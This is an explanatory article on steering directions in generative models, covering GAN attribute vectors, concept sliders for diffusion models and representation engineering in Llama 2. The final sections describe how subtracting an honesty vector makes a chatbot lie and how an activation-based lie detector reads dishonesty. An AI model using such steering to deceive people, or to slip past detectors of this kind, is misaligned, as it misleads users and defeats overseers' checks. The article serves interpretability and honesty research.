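# Representation engineering and concept sliders: steering directions in language models and image diffusion models

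## What a steering direction is and how the two kinds of model work

A steering direction is a vector, or a small change to a generative model's weights, that strengthens or weakens one concept in the model's output. Researchers have found such directions in language models, which write text, and in diffusion models, which make images. The concept can be a behavioural trait, such as honesty, or something visible, such as age or the weather.

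Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, prompted a chatbot to lie about the world's tallest mountain, and it did. They then kept the same prompt but added vectors for honesty to the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes for each piece of text. The model now correctly answered Mount Everest. When they subtracted the vectors from the activations of a model that had been answering honestly, it began to lie.

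*Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) did something similar with pictures. It trained a small add-on, with an adjustable scale, to the weights of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL. A positive setting makes the person in the generated picture look older and a negative setting makes them look younger, while the composition stays largely the same.

Both groups began with a contrast (honest against dishonest, old against young) and turned it into a direction inside a trained model. A single number, the strength, sets how far to move along the direction, and its sign sets which way. Neither method changes the user's prompt or retrains the whole model. The honesty vectors alter activations, while the age slider alters weights. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues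 (2025) survey more than 130 papers and count both kinds of change as representation engineering if the aim is to control a concept through the model's internal representations.

### How a language model produces text

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, often thousands of numbers long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a correction and adds it on:

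h ← h + attention(h)
h ← h + MLP(h)

This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) centred their analysis of how transformers compute on it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, another matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program converts these scores into probabilities, uses them to draw a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

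Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a steering vector added at layer 15 stays in the sum, and every later layer reads the altered total unless one of them cancels the vector. The effect also builds up over the text, because each word the vector changes becomes part of the input for every word after it. Since edits carry forward to later layers, edits at several layers can interfere with one another. When Zou and colleagues edited several layers with vectors specific to each input, they started with the earliest layer and recomputed the vector at each one.

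### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

A diffusion model learns from spoiled images. Its makers take a real image x₀, pick a timestep t, and mix in random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ shrinks as t grows. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 timesteps. With its settings, the weights at the halfway point are about 0.28 for the image and 0.96 for the noise, and the image's weight falls to about 0.006 by the last timestep. The network receives the noisy image xₜ and t, and estimates the noise ε. This estimate, ε̂(xₜ, t), is called the noise prediction, and training reduces its squared error, ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖².

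To make a new image, the process runs backwards from pure noise. At each timestep the program subtracts a portion of the predicted noise and, except at the very end, adds a little fresh noise z:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√(1 − βₜ)) · (xₜ − (βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) + σₜz

Here βₜ is the small share of noise for step t (ᾱₜ is the product of all the factors 1 − β up to t), and σₜ sets the amount of fresh noise. The same network is used at every timestep, so a given layer computes very different activations for pure noise and for a nearly finished image. Early steps determine the picture's layout and late steps its detail. Steering a diffusion model therefore requires choosing timesteps as well as layers. For example, *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) corrects the noise itself in the noisiest steps and uses directions in the activations from the middle steps onwards.

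Running diffusion on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained an autoencoder that compresses an image into a small grid called a latent, ran the diffusion on latents, and decoded the finished latent into pixels in one pass. Stable Diffusion works this way. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, used Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which turns a 256 × 256 colour image (196,608 numbers) into a latent of 4,096 numbers.

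The prompt enters the image model through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. At several layers, the model compares each position in the latent with all of these vectors and mixes a weighted combination of them into that position, so a word can affect one region of the picture more than another.

#### Classifier-free guidance

Images come out markedly better if the sampler exaggerates what the prompt contributes. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap way to do this. During training they replaced the condition c, which in a text-to-image model is the prompt, with an empty one, ∅, in a random share of cases, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At generation the program runs the network both ways and combines the results. In the notation of Peebles and Xie:

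ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ, ∅) + s · (ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ, ∅))

At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, s = 1 gives ordinary sampling with the prompt, and larger values push the prediction past the prompted one. If one coordinate of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, s = 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.7. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w)ε̂(c) − wε̂(∅), so their w is s − 1, which often confuses people comparing settings.

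Bayes' rule explains why the difference is useful. Up to a constant, log p(c|x) equals log p(x|c) − log p(x), so an image fits a prompt well if the prompt makes that image much more probable. The noise prediction approximates the gradient of log-probability, rescaled and with its sign reversed. Subtracting an enlarged difference therefore moves the picture towards a better fit. Ho and Salimans caution that a neural network's outputs need not be consistent gradients, so the difference may not be the gradient of any classifier. In practice, stronger guidance makes images sharper but less varied.

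Guidance is similar to steering. At each timestep, it runs the network twice with inputs that differ only in the prompt, subtracts one output from the other and multiplies the difference by a strength. It has to recompute this difference for every image, whereas a fixed steering vector is computed once from a set of examples and can then be used on any input.

#### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

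For years, the network that predicts the noise was a U-Net, a mostly convolutional design that shrinks the latent grid through several resolutions and then expands it again. Stable Diffusion's U-Net had about 860 million parameters, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) used a U-Net three times larger and added a second text encoder.

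Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer. Their model cuts the latent into patches and treats each patch as a token. A 32 × 32 latent with 2 × 2 patches gives 256 tokens, and the largest version represents each token as a vector of 1,152 numbers and passes the tokens through 28 blocks. That version beat all earlier diffusion models on the ImageNet benchmark at two resolutions, and they concluded that the U-Net's built-in assumptions about images were not crucial. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) reports that diffusion transformers have since become the dominant design in advanced models. Some of them let text and image tokens attend to each other instead of handling the prompt in separate cross-attention layers.

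The change from U-Nets to diffusion transformers makes it easier to transfer methods between text and image models. A diffusion transformer has a residual stream much like a language model's, with one vector of constant width per token, so an operation designed for one works on the other with little change. In a U-Net, the grid size and vector width change from level to level. A diffusion transformer still differs from a language model in that its tokens correspond to places in a picture and all its layers run again at every timestep.

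### Where a direction can act

Someone who wants to move a concept can intervene at four points. In the table, λ is the strength.

| Place | The change | In a language model | In an image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input or latent code | z becomes z + λv before the network runs | the vectors that encode the prompt | the encoded prompt, or the random vector from which a generator makes a picture |
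| Activations | h becomes h + λv during the run | the residual stream, at chosen layers and tokens | a U-Net layer or transformer block, at chosen timesteps |
| Weights | W becomes W + λBA | matrices in attention or MLP layers | matrices in the noise-predicting network |
| Output prediction | the result changes before sampling | the scores for the next token | the noise prediction, as in classifier-free guidance |

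In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare a language model's behaviour to a path through a landscape. Prompting changes where the path starts, fine-tuning reshapes the ground, and activation steering deflects the path partway along. They trace steering back to earlier image generators, in which researchers changed facial expressions by moving a latent code along a line.

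The weight change in the table is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It keeps a trained matrix W frozen and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r far smaller than d or k. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and r = 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning would adjust a million. Gandikota and colleagues use λ as the slider because users can change it at generation time without further training.

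A LoRA is similar to a steering vector, despite the differences in the table. Given an input x, the adapted layer outputs Wx + λB(Ax). At r = 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the LoRA adds the fixed direction b to the output, scaled by λ(a·x). This scale depends on the input, whereas a plain steering vector is added with the same strength for every input.

### The linear representation hypothesis

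Adding one vector can work on many inputs only if the model encodes the concept in roughly the same way in all of them. According to the linear representation hypothesis, it does, because high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which the length of an activation's projection onto the direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. The same direction can then be used to detect the concept and to change it.

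*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak claim, that some features are approximately linear, from a strong claim, that all or the vast majority are. Steering needs only the weak claim, and only for the concept being steered. Ostermann and colleagues also base their argument on approximate linearity. If the strong claim means that every concept has a single direction, days of the week and months are known counterexamples, because language models represent them as circles, which take two dimensions.

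Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. It may mean that a constant offset separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it, that a linear formula can read the concept off an activation, or that an activation is a sum of many feature directions. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support another. In an experiment that supports this point, Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for how desirable a described situation is. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, gave the direction that predicted best, but moving activations along it changed the model's output little or not at all. The difference of means gave a direction that worked well for both prediction and steering. These results concern text; researchers have tested the hypothesis separately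 in image models, on attributes such as smiling and age.

### The difference of means, worked through

The difference of means is the simplest recipe for a direction. Collect activations on inputs that show the concept and on inputs that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

The best inputs are contrast pairs, which are two texts or images that ideally differ only in the concept of interest. Averaging over the pairs cancels random differences but keeps anything that varies along with the concept. If most of the old faces in the examples are men, v will encode gender as well as age, and steering age will also change gender. This unwanted change in a second attribute is called entanglement. Even data that looks clean may not prevent it, because models pack many features into overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Signatures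 of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that other factors in a finite dataset can contaminate the recovered direction even when the concept itself is linear.

Suppose a layer computes only two numbers. Its average activation is (3, 4) with the concept and (1, 0) without it, so the steering direction v is the difference, (2, 4). A new input gives the activation h = (2, 1). The dot product of h and v is 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8, which measures how much of the concept h contains. The same calculation gives 22 for the average with the concept and 2 for the average without it, so h's score is closer to the average without the concept.

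Adding the direction at strength 0.5 gives

h + 0.5v = (2, 1) + (1, 2) = (3, 3)

with a dot product of 18, now on the side of the inputs that have the concept. To remove the concept, one can instead project v out of h, which means subtracting the part of h that lies along v:

h − ((h·v)/(v·v)) · v = (2, 1) − (8/20) · (2, 4) = (1.2, −0.6)

The dot product is now 0. Inputs without the concept average 2, so projection does not make h typical of them. It removes all differences between inputs along v.

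The length of v also affects addition but not projection. Doubling v to (4, 8) changes the result of adding it at strength 0.5 to (4, 5), but projecting it out still gives (1.2, −0.6). Yao and colleagues point to a study of refusal in chatbots that added such a vector at its full length but normalised it before projecting it out, then reported both results as evidence for a single direction. They argue that both procedures are sound, but that the first concerns a displacement of a definite size and the second concerns a line, which has no definite size. Unlike addition, projection also depends on the scale of each axis. If the first of the two numbers were measured in units half as large, addition would give the same answer after conversion back, but projection would give (0.75, −1.5).

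### How researchers score an edit

Four automatic measures recur in the literature, three for images and one for text.

- CLIP score: the similarity between an image and a text according to CLIP, a pair of networks that map pictures and captions into one space; higher means a closer match.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity): the distance between two images in the activations of a vision network; 0 means identical, and a low value means that an edit left most of the picture alone.
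- FID (Fréchet inception distance): the distance between the statistics of a set of generated images and those of a set of real ones, again in a vision network's activations; lower is better.
- Perplexity: the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of a text; a value of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens, and lower usually means more fluent.

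An edit that does nothing has a perfect LPIPS, so Gandikota and colleagues report it alongside the change in CLIP score. FID depends on the reference images. For one model, Ho and colleagues obtained 3.17 against the training set and 5.24 against the test set. Peebles and Xie add that small implementation details also affect FID, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. A language model steered too strongly may repeat one phrase over and over, and perplexity can miss this failure because repetition is easy to predict.

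## Face attributes in generative adversarial networks

By 2015, researchers were steering image generators called generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced the year before. Work on steering language models came later. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) lists a 2020 method, which used a classifier to perturb a language model's activations, as an early antecedent.

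A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, into an image. The discriminator D receives an image and estimates the probability that it is a real one. With x standing for a real image, the quantity they compete over is

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

Training adjusts D to raise this sum and G to lower it, so the generator's images become harder to tell from photographs. After training, only the generator is needed. It produces an image in a single pass, with no timesteps, and the same z always gives the same image, so researchers can change z slightly and see exactly what the change did. Training does not assign age or a smile to any part of z, so researchers had to find where these attributes were.

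### From word vectors to the smile vector

The idea of adding and subtracting concepts came from work on text. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues showed that word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, turn some analogies into arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "queen". The difference "woman" − "man" acts here as a steering direction that changes the gender of "king" but not the rank.

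Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for the same structure in the latent codes of a GAN that generated faces. They subtracted the code for a man without glasses from the code for a man with glasses, then added the code for a woman without glasses, and the result generated a woman with glasses. Using one image per concept gave unstable results, since a single code also determines the hair, the lighting and everything else in the picture. Averaging the codes of three images per concept made the results consistent. The same arithmetic on raw pixels gave a noisy overlap of misaligned faces. They also made a "turn" vector from the averaged codes of faces looking left and right, and adding it to the codes of other, random faces rotated their heads.

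Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, used a whole dataset instead of three images. A plain GAN cannot turn a photograph into a latent code, so they trained one together with an encoder that can. They encoded the photographs in CelebA, a set of 202,599 faces with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "eyeglasses" and "bangs". For each label, they subtracted the mean code of faces without the attribute from the mean code of faces with it. When they added the difference for bangs to a face's code, the new hair matched the colour and texture of the old. They warned that the method would have trouble with attributes that usually occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick.

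The most famous of these directions is the smile vector, which White (2016) computed in *Sampling Generative Networks* using Larsen and colleagues' method. White ran an online service that added smiles to photographs and removed them, and noticed that removing a smile also made the face look more male. This happened because men make up, by White's count, about 48% of the unsmiling faces in CelebA but only about 35% of the smiling ones, so the difference of means included some gender difference. White eliminated the gender change by duplicating images until the groups were balanced.

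Balancing needs a label for the unwanted attribute, and sometimes there is none. CelebA, for example, has no brightness label, and a vector for removing blur also brightened the picture, probably because the dataset's labellers were more likely to call dark images blurry. White instead blurred copies of a large set of images with a filter and took the difference between the averages of the two sets. Each copy differed from its original only in blur, so the two formed a true contrast pair. The new vector sharpened images without brightening them.

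The smile vector could also detect smiles. The dot product of the vector with a face's code gave a smile score, and a threshold on that score classified 87% of CelebA faces correctly with a variational autoencoder and 68% with a GAN. Always answering "not smiling" would have been correct about 52% of the time.

### Moving activations instead of latent codes

Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, edited photographs without a generator. They used VGG-19, an image classifier, and wrote φ(x) for its activations on a photograph x. Their attribute vector w was again a difference of means, this time between activations. To add a beard to a man, they computed φ(x) + αw, then used gradient descent on the pixels to find an image whose activations were close to that target.

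To keep other differences, such as age, out of w, they averaged only the 100 images in each group that were most similar to the photograph being edited. Each photograph therefore has its own vector. They used three layers together, because deeper layers suit straight-line edits better but earlier ones keep more of the picture's detail. In a blind comparison on 38 photographs, all of men, people preferred the results to those of a GAN-based autoencoder by 12 to 1. The lead was smallest for ageing (4.6 to 1) and largest for eyeglasses (38 to 1).

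The formula φ(x) + αw has the same form as activation steering, h + λv, but VGG-19 doesn't generate images, so each edit needs a separate search for an image that matches the changed activations. Radford and colleagues had already come closer to steering a model while it generates. They drew boxes around 52 windows in generated bedrooms, fitted a classifier to tell window activations from others in one of the generator's last layers, and switched off the 200 feature maps that counted towards "window". The generator then mostly stopped drawing windows, replacing some with doors or mirrors. Image quality fell, but the layout of the rooms stayed similar.

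### InterFaceGAN

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, took their directions from a classifier instead of from averages. Their method, InterFaceGAN, works as follows:

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random latent codes of 512 numbers each.
2. Have a separate network, which learned from CelebA's labels, score every face for an attribute such as age.
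3. Keep the 10,000 codes with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Train a linear support vector machine on 70% of these codes to separate the two groups.

The classifier's boundary is a flat surface, n·z = 0, and the steering direction n is the unit vector perpendicular to it. Replacing z with z + αn edits the face. The boundaries for five attributes were each more than 95% accurate on held-out codes from the two extremes. On the remaining random faces, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose. Age was lowest because most people are neither clearly old nor clearly young.

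These classifier directions steered well, whereas Zou and colleagues found that a logistic-regression direction had little or no effect on a language model. The difference is probably due in large part to how the data is distributed. The codes in InterFaceGAN come from a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, so if an attribute depends only on n·z, the classifier's normal vector and the difference of means point the same way by symmetry. A language model's activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the two methods can give quite different vectors.

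The strength can also be measured against the known distribution of codes. For a random code, n·z has a standard deviation of 1, and fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary. Shen and colleagues found that when they moved a code farther than that, the generated face no longer looked like the same person.

#### Removing an entangled attribute

When Shen and colleagues made a face older, it often also became more male or acquired glasses. The directions themselves predict this entanglement. With these codes, the correlation between two scores n₁·z and n₂·z is exactly n₁·n₂, the cosine of the angle between the directions. The measured correlations between attributes in the generated faces came close:

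| Pair of attributes | Cosine of the directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and smile | 0.04 | 0.02 |

They attribute the overlaps partly to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. Their remedy is to subtract from the first direction whatever part of it lies along the second:

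n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

Suppose codes have only two numbers, the age direction is n₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and the glasses direction is n₂ = (1, 0). Then n₁·n₂ = 0.8, and the new direction is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 · (1, 0) = (0, 0.6). Its dot product with n₂ is 0, so moving along it doesn't change the glasses score.

A young face without glasses at z = (−1, −1) has an age score of −1.4 and a glasses score of −1. Adding 2n₁ moves it to (0.6, 0.2), where both scores are 0.6, so the face is now old and wears glasses. The corrected direction raises the age score by only 0.36 per unit of strength, so the same ageing takes a strength of about 5.6. This edit ends at (−1, 2.33), with an age score of 0.6 and a glasses score still at −1. It moves the code 3.33 units instead of 2, which brings it nearer to the region where faces lose their identity. At the real cosine of 0.38, the corrected edit moves the code only about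 8% farther than the uncorrected one.

To hold several attributes fixed while editing another, one subtracts from the edited attribute's direction, n₁, the part that lies in the space spanned by the fixed attributes' directions. Shen and colleagues used this method to add glasses to faces while preserving age and gender.

The correction did not work in every case. StyleGAN, a later face generator, first converts z into a second code w, and edits to w usually disturb other attributes less. Age edits to w could still add glasses, however. The age direction was already almost at right angles to the glasses direction, so subtracting the overlap changed almost nothing. Evidently the classifier for glasses had not captured every way the generator could produce them. A cosine of zero between two directions is therefore only weak evidence that the attributes are independent, and one has to check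 the edited images.

### How far a direction can go

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, needed no attribute labels, because they studied changes that a simple program can make, such as zooming, shifting and recolouring. They generated an image, edited it with the program, and trained a vector w so that moving the latent code would reproduce the edit:

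minimise the average of ‖G(z + αw) − edit(G(z), α)‖²

One such vector worked across many kinds of object, but its effect was limited. Moving further along the zoom direction eventually stopped enlarging a Persian cat, and a direction that turned red sports cars blue left fire engines red.

Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the training photographs limited the edits, since nearly all fire engines in them are red. They measured how much each class varied in the training data and how far the direction could move it. The two were positively correlated for all four properties they tested, from 0.28 for horizontal shifts to 0.59 for brightness, so variety in the data accounts for only about 8% to 35% of the differences between classes. They also added edited copies to a training set of handwritten digits. The digits then kept their shape under larger edits, and training the generator together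 with the direction helped further. Neither method worked on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. StyleGAN produced green faces, so the training data is not a hard limit.

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) reports similar limits. A direction that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on children, and one that added lipstick had little effect on men. A steering direction can therefore work on average but fail on a whole group of inputs.

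### Principal components and single channels

Those wrinkles came from GANSpace, a method that finds directions without being given a concept. It samples a million latent codes and runs principal component analysis to find the directions along which the codes vary most. A person then names each direction by looking at how the pictures change along it. For StyleGAN, the computation took about two minutes. BigGAN, a generator for many kinds of object, has no w, so the analysis runs on its activations and a regression maps the directions back to z. The GANSpace interface gives each direction a slider marked in standard deviations. For the first ten or so components, images stayed realistic only between about −2 and 2, while a later component for the roundness of a face worked from −20 to 20.

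The principal components are also entangled. In a face model, the second largest component mixed head rotation with gender. Härkönen and colleagues isolated a fairly pure rotation by applying the same direction only to StyleGAN's first three layers. This worked because the early layers control a picture's geometry and the later ones control its colours and lighting.

*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) made the edits smaller still. Each layer of StyleGAN2 uses an affine map to convert w into style numbers, one for each channel of the layer. A full-size face model has 9,088 of them in total. Changing w alters many style numbers at once, but they can also be changed one at a time, each altering a single channel. On a scale where 1 means that each number controls at most one attribute, z scored 0.31, w 0.54 and the style numbers 0.75.

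To find the channel for grey hair, Wu and colleagues averaged the style numbers of grey-haired faces and looked for those that differed most consistently from the average over all faces. Ten to thirty examples were usually enough, whereas InterFaceGAN collects 20,000. Sixteen of 26 attributes had at least one channel that controlled them, and grey hair and gender had exactly one each. In a comparison covering gender, grey hair and lipstick, single-channel edits disturbed other attributes less than InterFaceGAN and GANSpace edits did. Wu and colleagues found no such channel for "young", which they count among the typically entangled attributes. This is unsurprising, because youth shows in the skin, the hair and the shape of the face. Gandikota and colleagues later turned StyleGAN channels into sliders for a diffusion model.

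### What the language-model papers took over

The two papers that did most to establish steering vectors for language models both cite this research. Under the heading "Latent space arithmetic", Turner and colleagues credit Larsen and White with the smile direction and Mikolov with word arithmetic. Zou and colleagues cite Radford, Upchurch and Shen, among others, for finding and editing concepts in image generators.

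The citations show that both groups knew of the image work, but not that they based their methods on it. Both describe it loosely. Turner and colleagues refer to shifting activations to produce smiles, although Larsen and White shifted latent codes. Zou and colleagues list Upchurch under the latent spaces of image generators, although that method used a classifier. Both groups also cite other influences. Turner and colleagues take the term "steering vector" from a 2022 paper on language models by Subramani and colleagues, although Jahanian and colleagues had used "steering" for latent space three years earlier. Zou and colleagues credit cognitive neuroscience, particularly the view that thought is best studied through patterns across populations of neurons.

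Turner and colleagues use the same arithmetic as the image papers. They subtract the activations of one prompt from those of another, multiply the difference by a strength and add it to a new input. They could have got this from the image papers or directly from word vectors, since they cite both. The borrowing that the papers document went from text to images. Larsen and colleagues write that word vectors inspired their attribute vectors, and Radford and colleagues tested whether a GAN had the same structure as word vectors.

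Finding a direction takes fewer examples in a language model than in a GAN. Radford and colleagues could not get stable results from single images, but Turner and colleagues need only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". This is easier with text because a writer can change one word and keep the rest of the prompt, whereas two faces from a GAN differ in many ways besides the one of interest.

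## The honesty direction in Llama 2

Zou and colleagues named representation engineering in October 2023 and divided it into two tasks. Reading means finding a direction that shows how strongly a concept is present in a model's activations. Control means modifying the activations, or the weights that produce them, to change the model's output.

The main example in "Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" is honesty in Llama 2, a family of chat models from Meta with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. The paper calls a model truthful if its statements are correct and honest if its statements match its beliefs. For example, a model that believes a popular myth and repeats it is honest but not truthful.

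### Finding the reading vector

Zou and colleagues compare their reading method, Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), to a brain scan. For honesty it works as follows:

1. Take true statements about the world and put each one after two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person.
2. Cut each statement off after its first token, after its second, and so on. At every cut, record the last token's activation under both instructions. The two texts form a contrast pair.
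3. Subtract the dishonest activation from the honest one, scale the difference to length 1, and reverse the sign of every second difference.
4. Run principal component analysis on the differences. The first component is the reading vector, and each layer has its own.
5. To score new text, take the dot product of its activations with the reading vector.

Step 3 reverses signs because principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. If every difference ran from dishonest to honest, that average would be the honesty direction, and the subtraction would remove it. Suppose the differences are (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1), where the first number is honesty and the second is noise. Subtracting their average, (2, 0), leaves only noise. With every second sign reversed, the differences become (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). These average to zero and vary most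 along the first axis, so the first principal component is the honesty direction. A principal component has no preferred sign, so a few labelled examples are used to determine which end is honest.

The vector separated held-out examples of the two instructions with over 90% accuracy. Zou and colleagues then built a lie detector that sums the negated honesty scores over the middle 20 layers at each token. In one test, a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook must report a grade of D−. The model's answer was honest, but when the prompt added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the answer gave the grade as B+ and the detector responded more strongly. The detector also responded to the words "say that I did better" in the honest answer, which mention lying only to reject it, so it reacts to the subject of lying as well as to lies. Zou and colleagues tested it on individual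 scenarios and left a full evaluation to later work, so its error rate on spontaneous lies is unknown.

LAT uses a different template to read a concept such as the truthfulness of an answer. It prompts the model to consider how truthful the answer is, ends the prompt with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", and records the activation of the last token. Here Zou and colleagues pair texts at random and without labels. The first principal component still captures truthfulness if the texts differ mainly in how truthful they are. With few examples, it may capture something superficial instead, and Zou and colleagues warn that a small share of runs can do much worse for this reason.

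### Reading results on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues used the multiple-choice version in which only one of the answers listed for each question is true. Standard scoring picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. LAT instead puts each answer into the truthfulness template and picks the one with the highest score on the reading vector, without changing the model.

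| Llama 2 model | Standard scoring | Asking the model to rate each answer | Reading vector, three sets of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |
| Average | 32.3% | 47.2% | 56.8–60.7% |

The three sets of examples were fifty science questions from another benchmark, five items generated by the 13B model, and the six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA. The sets gave similar accuracy despite their different sources, which is good evidence that the vector captures something general about truthfulness.

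Zou and colleagues attribute the low standard scores largely to dishonesty, meaning that the model gives answers that contradict its own concept of truth. This doesn't follow from the table. Standard scoring adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which favours short and familiar wording whether or not the answer is true. Asking the 70B model to rate each answer closed about three quarters of the gap between standard scoring and the best reading vector. The activations evidently contain information that standard scoring doesn't capture, but this doesn't show that the model lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, similarly says that benchmarks such as TruthfulQA do not typically measure whether a model knowingly states something false.

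The choice of token also affects how much the prompt changes accuracy. Zou and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggests a random rating. With the 7B model, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 53.9% to 37.9% when they read the last token. When they read the middle token of the word "truthfulness" in the template, accuracy fell only from 52.4% to 51.8%.

### Three controllers and three operations

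The control experiments went back to standard scoring. They therefore measure whether the model itself now gives the true answer a higher probability. Zou and colleagues tried three controllers, their term for whatever changes the activations:

- The reading vector, which they compute once and apply to every input.
- The contrast vector, which they compute afresh for each input. The model processes the same text with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and with "Give an untruthful answer", and the difference between the two activations is the vector.
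- Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), which trains a LoRA to reproduce the effect of contrast vectors.

A vector v can change an activation h in three ways: by adding or subtracting v, by projecting v out, or by signed addition, which gives

h + sign(h·v) · v

Signed addition pushes an activation further towards whichever side it is already on. With v = (2, 4), the activation (2, 1) has a positive dot product and moves to (4, 5), while (−2, −1) has a negative one and moves to (−4, −5). Signed addition suits cases where the model already makes a distinction and the aim is to sharpen it. For honesty, Zou and colleagues used plain addition and compared it with a variant of Turner and colleagues' activation addition.

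| Llama 2 model | No control | Activation addition | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 33.7% | 34.1% | 47.9% | 42.3% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 38.8% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 47.5% |

The reading vector helped least of the three controllers, adding 3 points on the 7B model and 6.5 on the 13B. Reading was far easier than control, since a vector had picked out the true answer for the 7B model more than 55% of the time. The comparison is not exact because the two experiments used different vectors. The control vector came from applying the truthful and untruthful instructions to Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses not specifically related to TruthfulQA.

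A contrast vector can do better because it depends on the question. In the 7B model, Zou and colleagues recomputed the vector at each of eight layers and added a quarter of it to the activations. This takes more than three times the computation of an ordinary run. The method resembles classifier-free guidance in image models, although guidance changes the final prediction rather than the activations.

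### What LoRRA trains the model to match

LoRRA moves the cost of the contrast vector from generation to training. Each training step takes an instruction and its response from Alpaca and makes three versions: x without any addition, x⁺ with the request for a truthful answer and x⁻ with the request for an untruthful one. Write R(M, x) for the activations of the frozen model M at one layer, and M′ for the same model with the LoRA attached. At each target layer the algorithm computes

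c = R(M, x⁺) − R(M, x⁻)
p = R(M′, x)
t = R(M, x) + αc + βv
loss = ‖m(p − t)‖

The first line computes the contrast vector c with the frozen model M. The second computes p, the adapted model's activation on the plain input. The third sets the target t to the frozen model's activation plus α times c and, optionally, β times the reading vector v. The last line computes the loss, which measures how far p is from t on the response only, since the mask m zeroes everything before it. Training changes only the LoRA to reduce this loss.

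Suppose a layer computes two numbers. The frozen model gives (2, 1) on the plain input, (2.2, 1.1) with the truthful instruction and (2.0, 0.7) with the untruthful one. The contrast vector is the difference between the last two, (0.2, 0.4). At α = 5 and β = 0, the target is (2, 1) + (1, 2) = (3, 3). The LoRA must learn to produce (3, 3) from the plain input, with neither instruction present.

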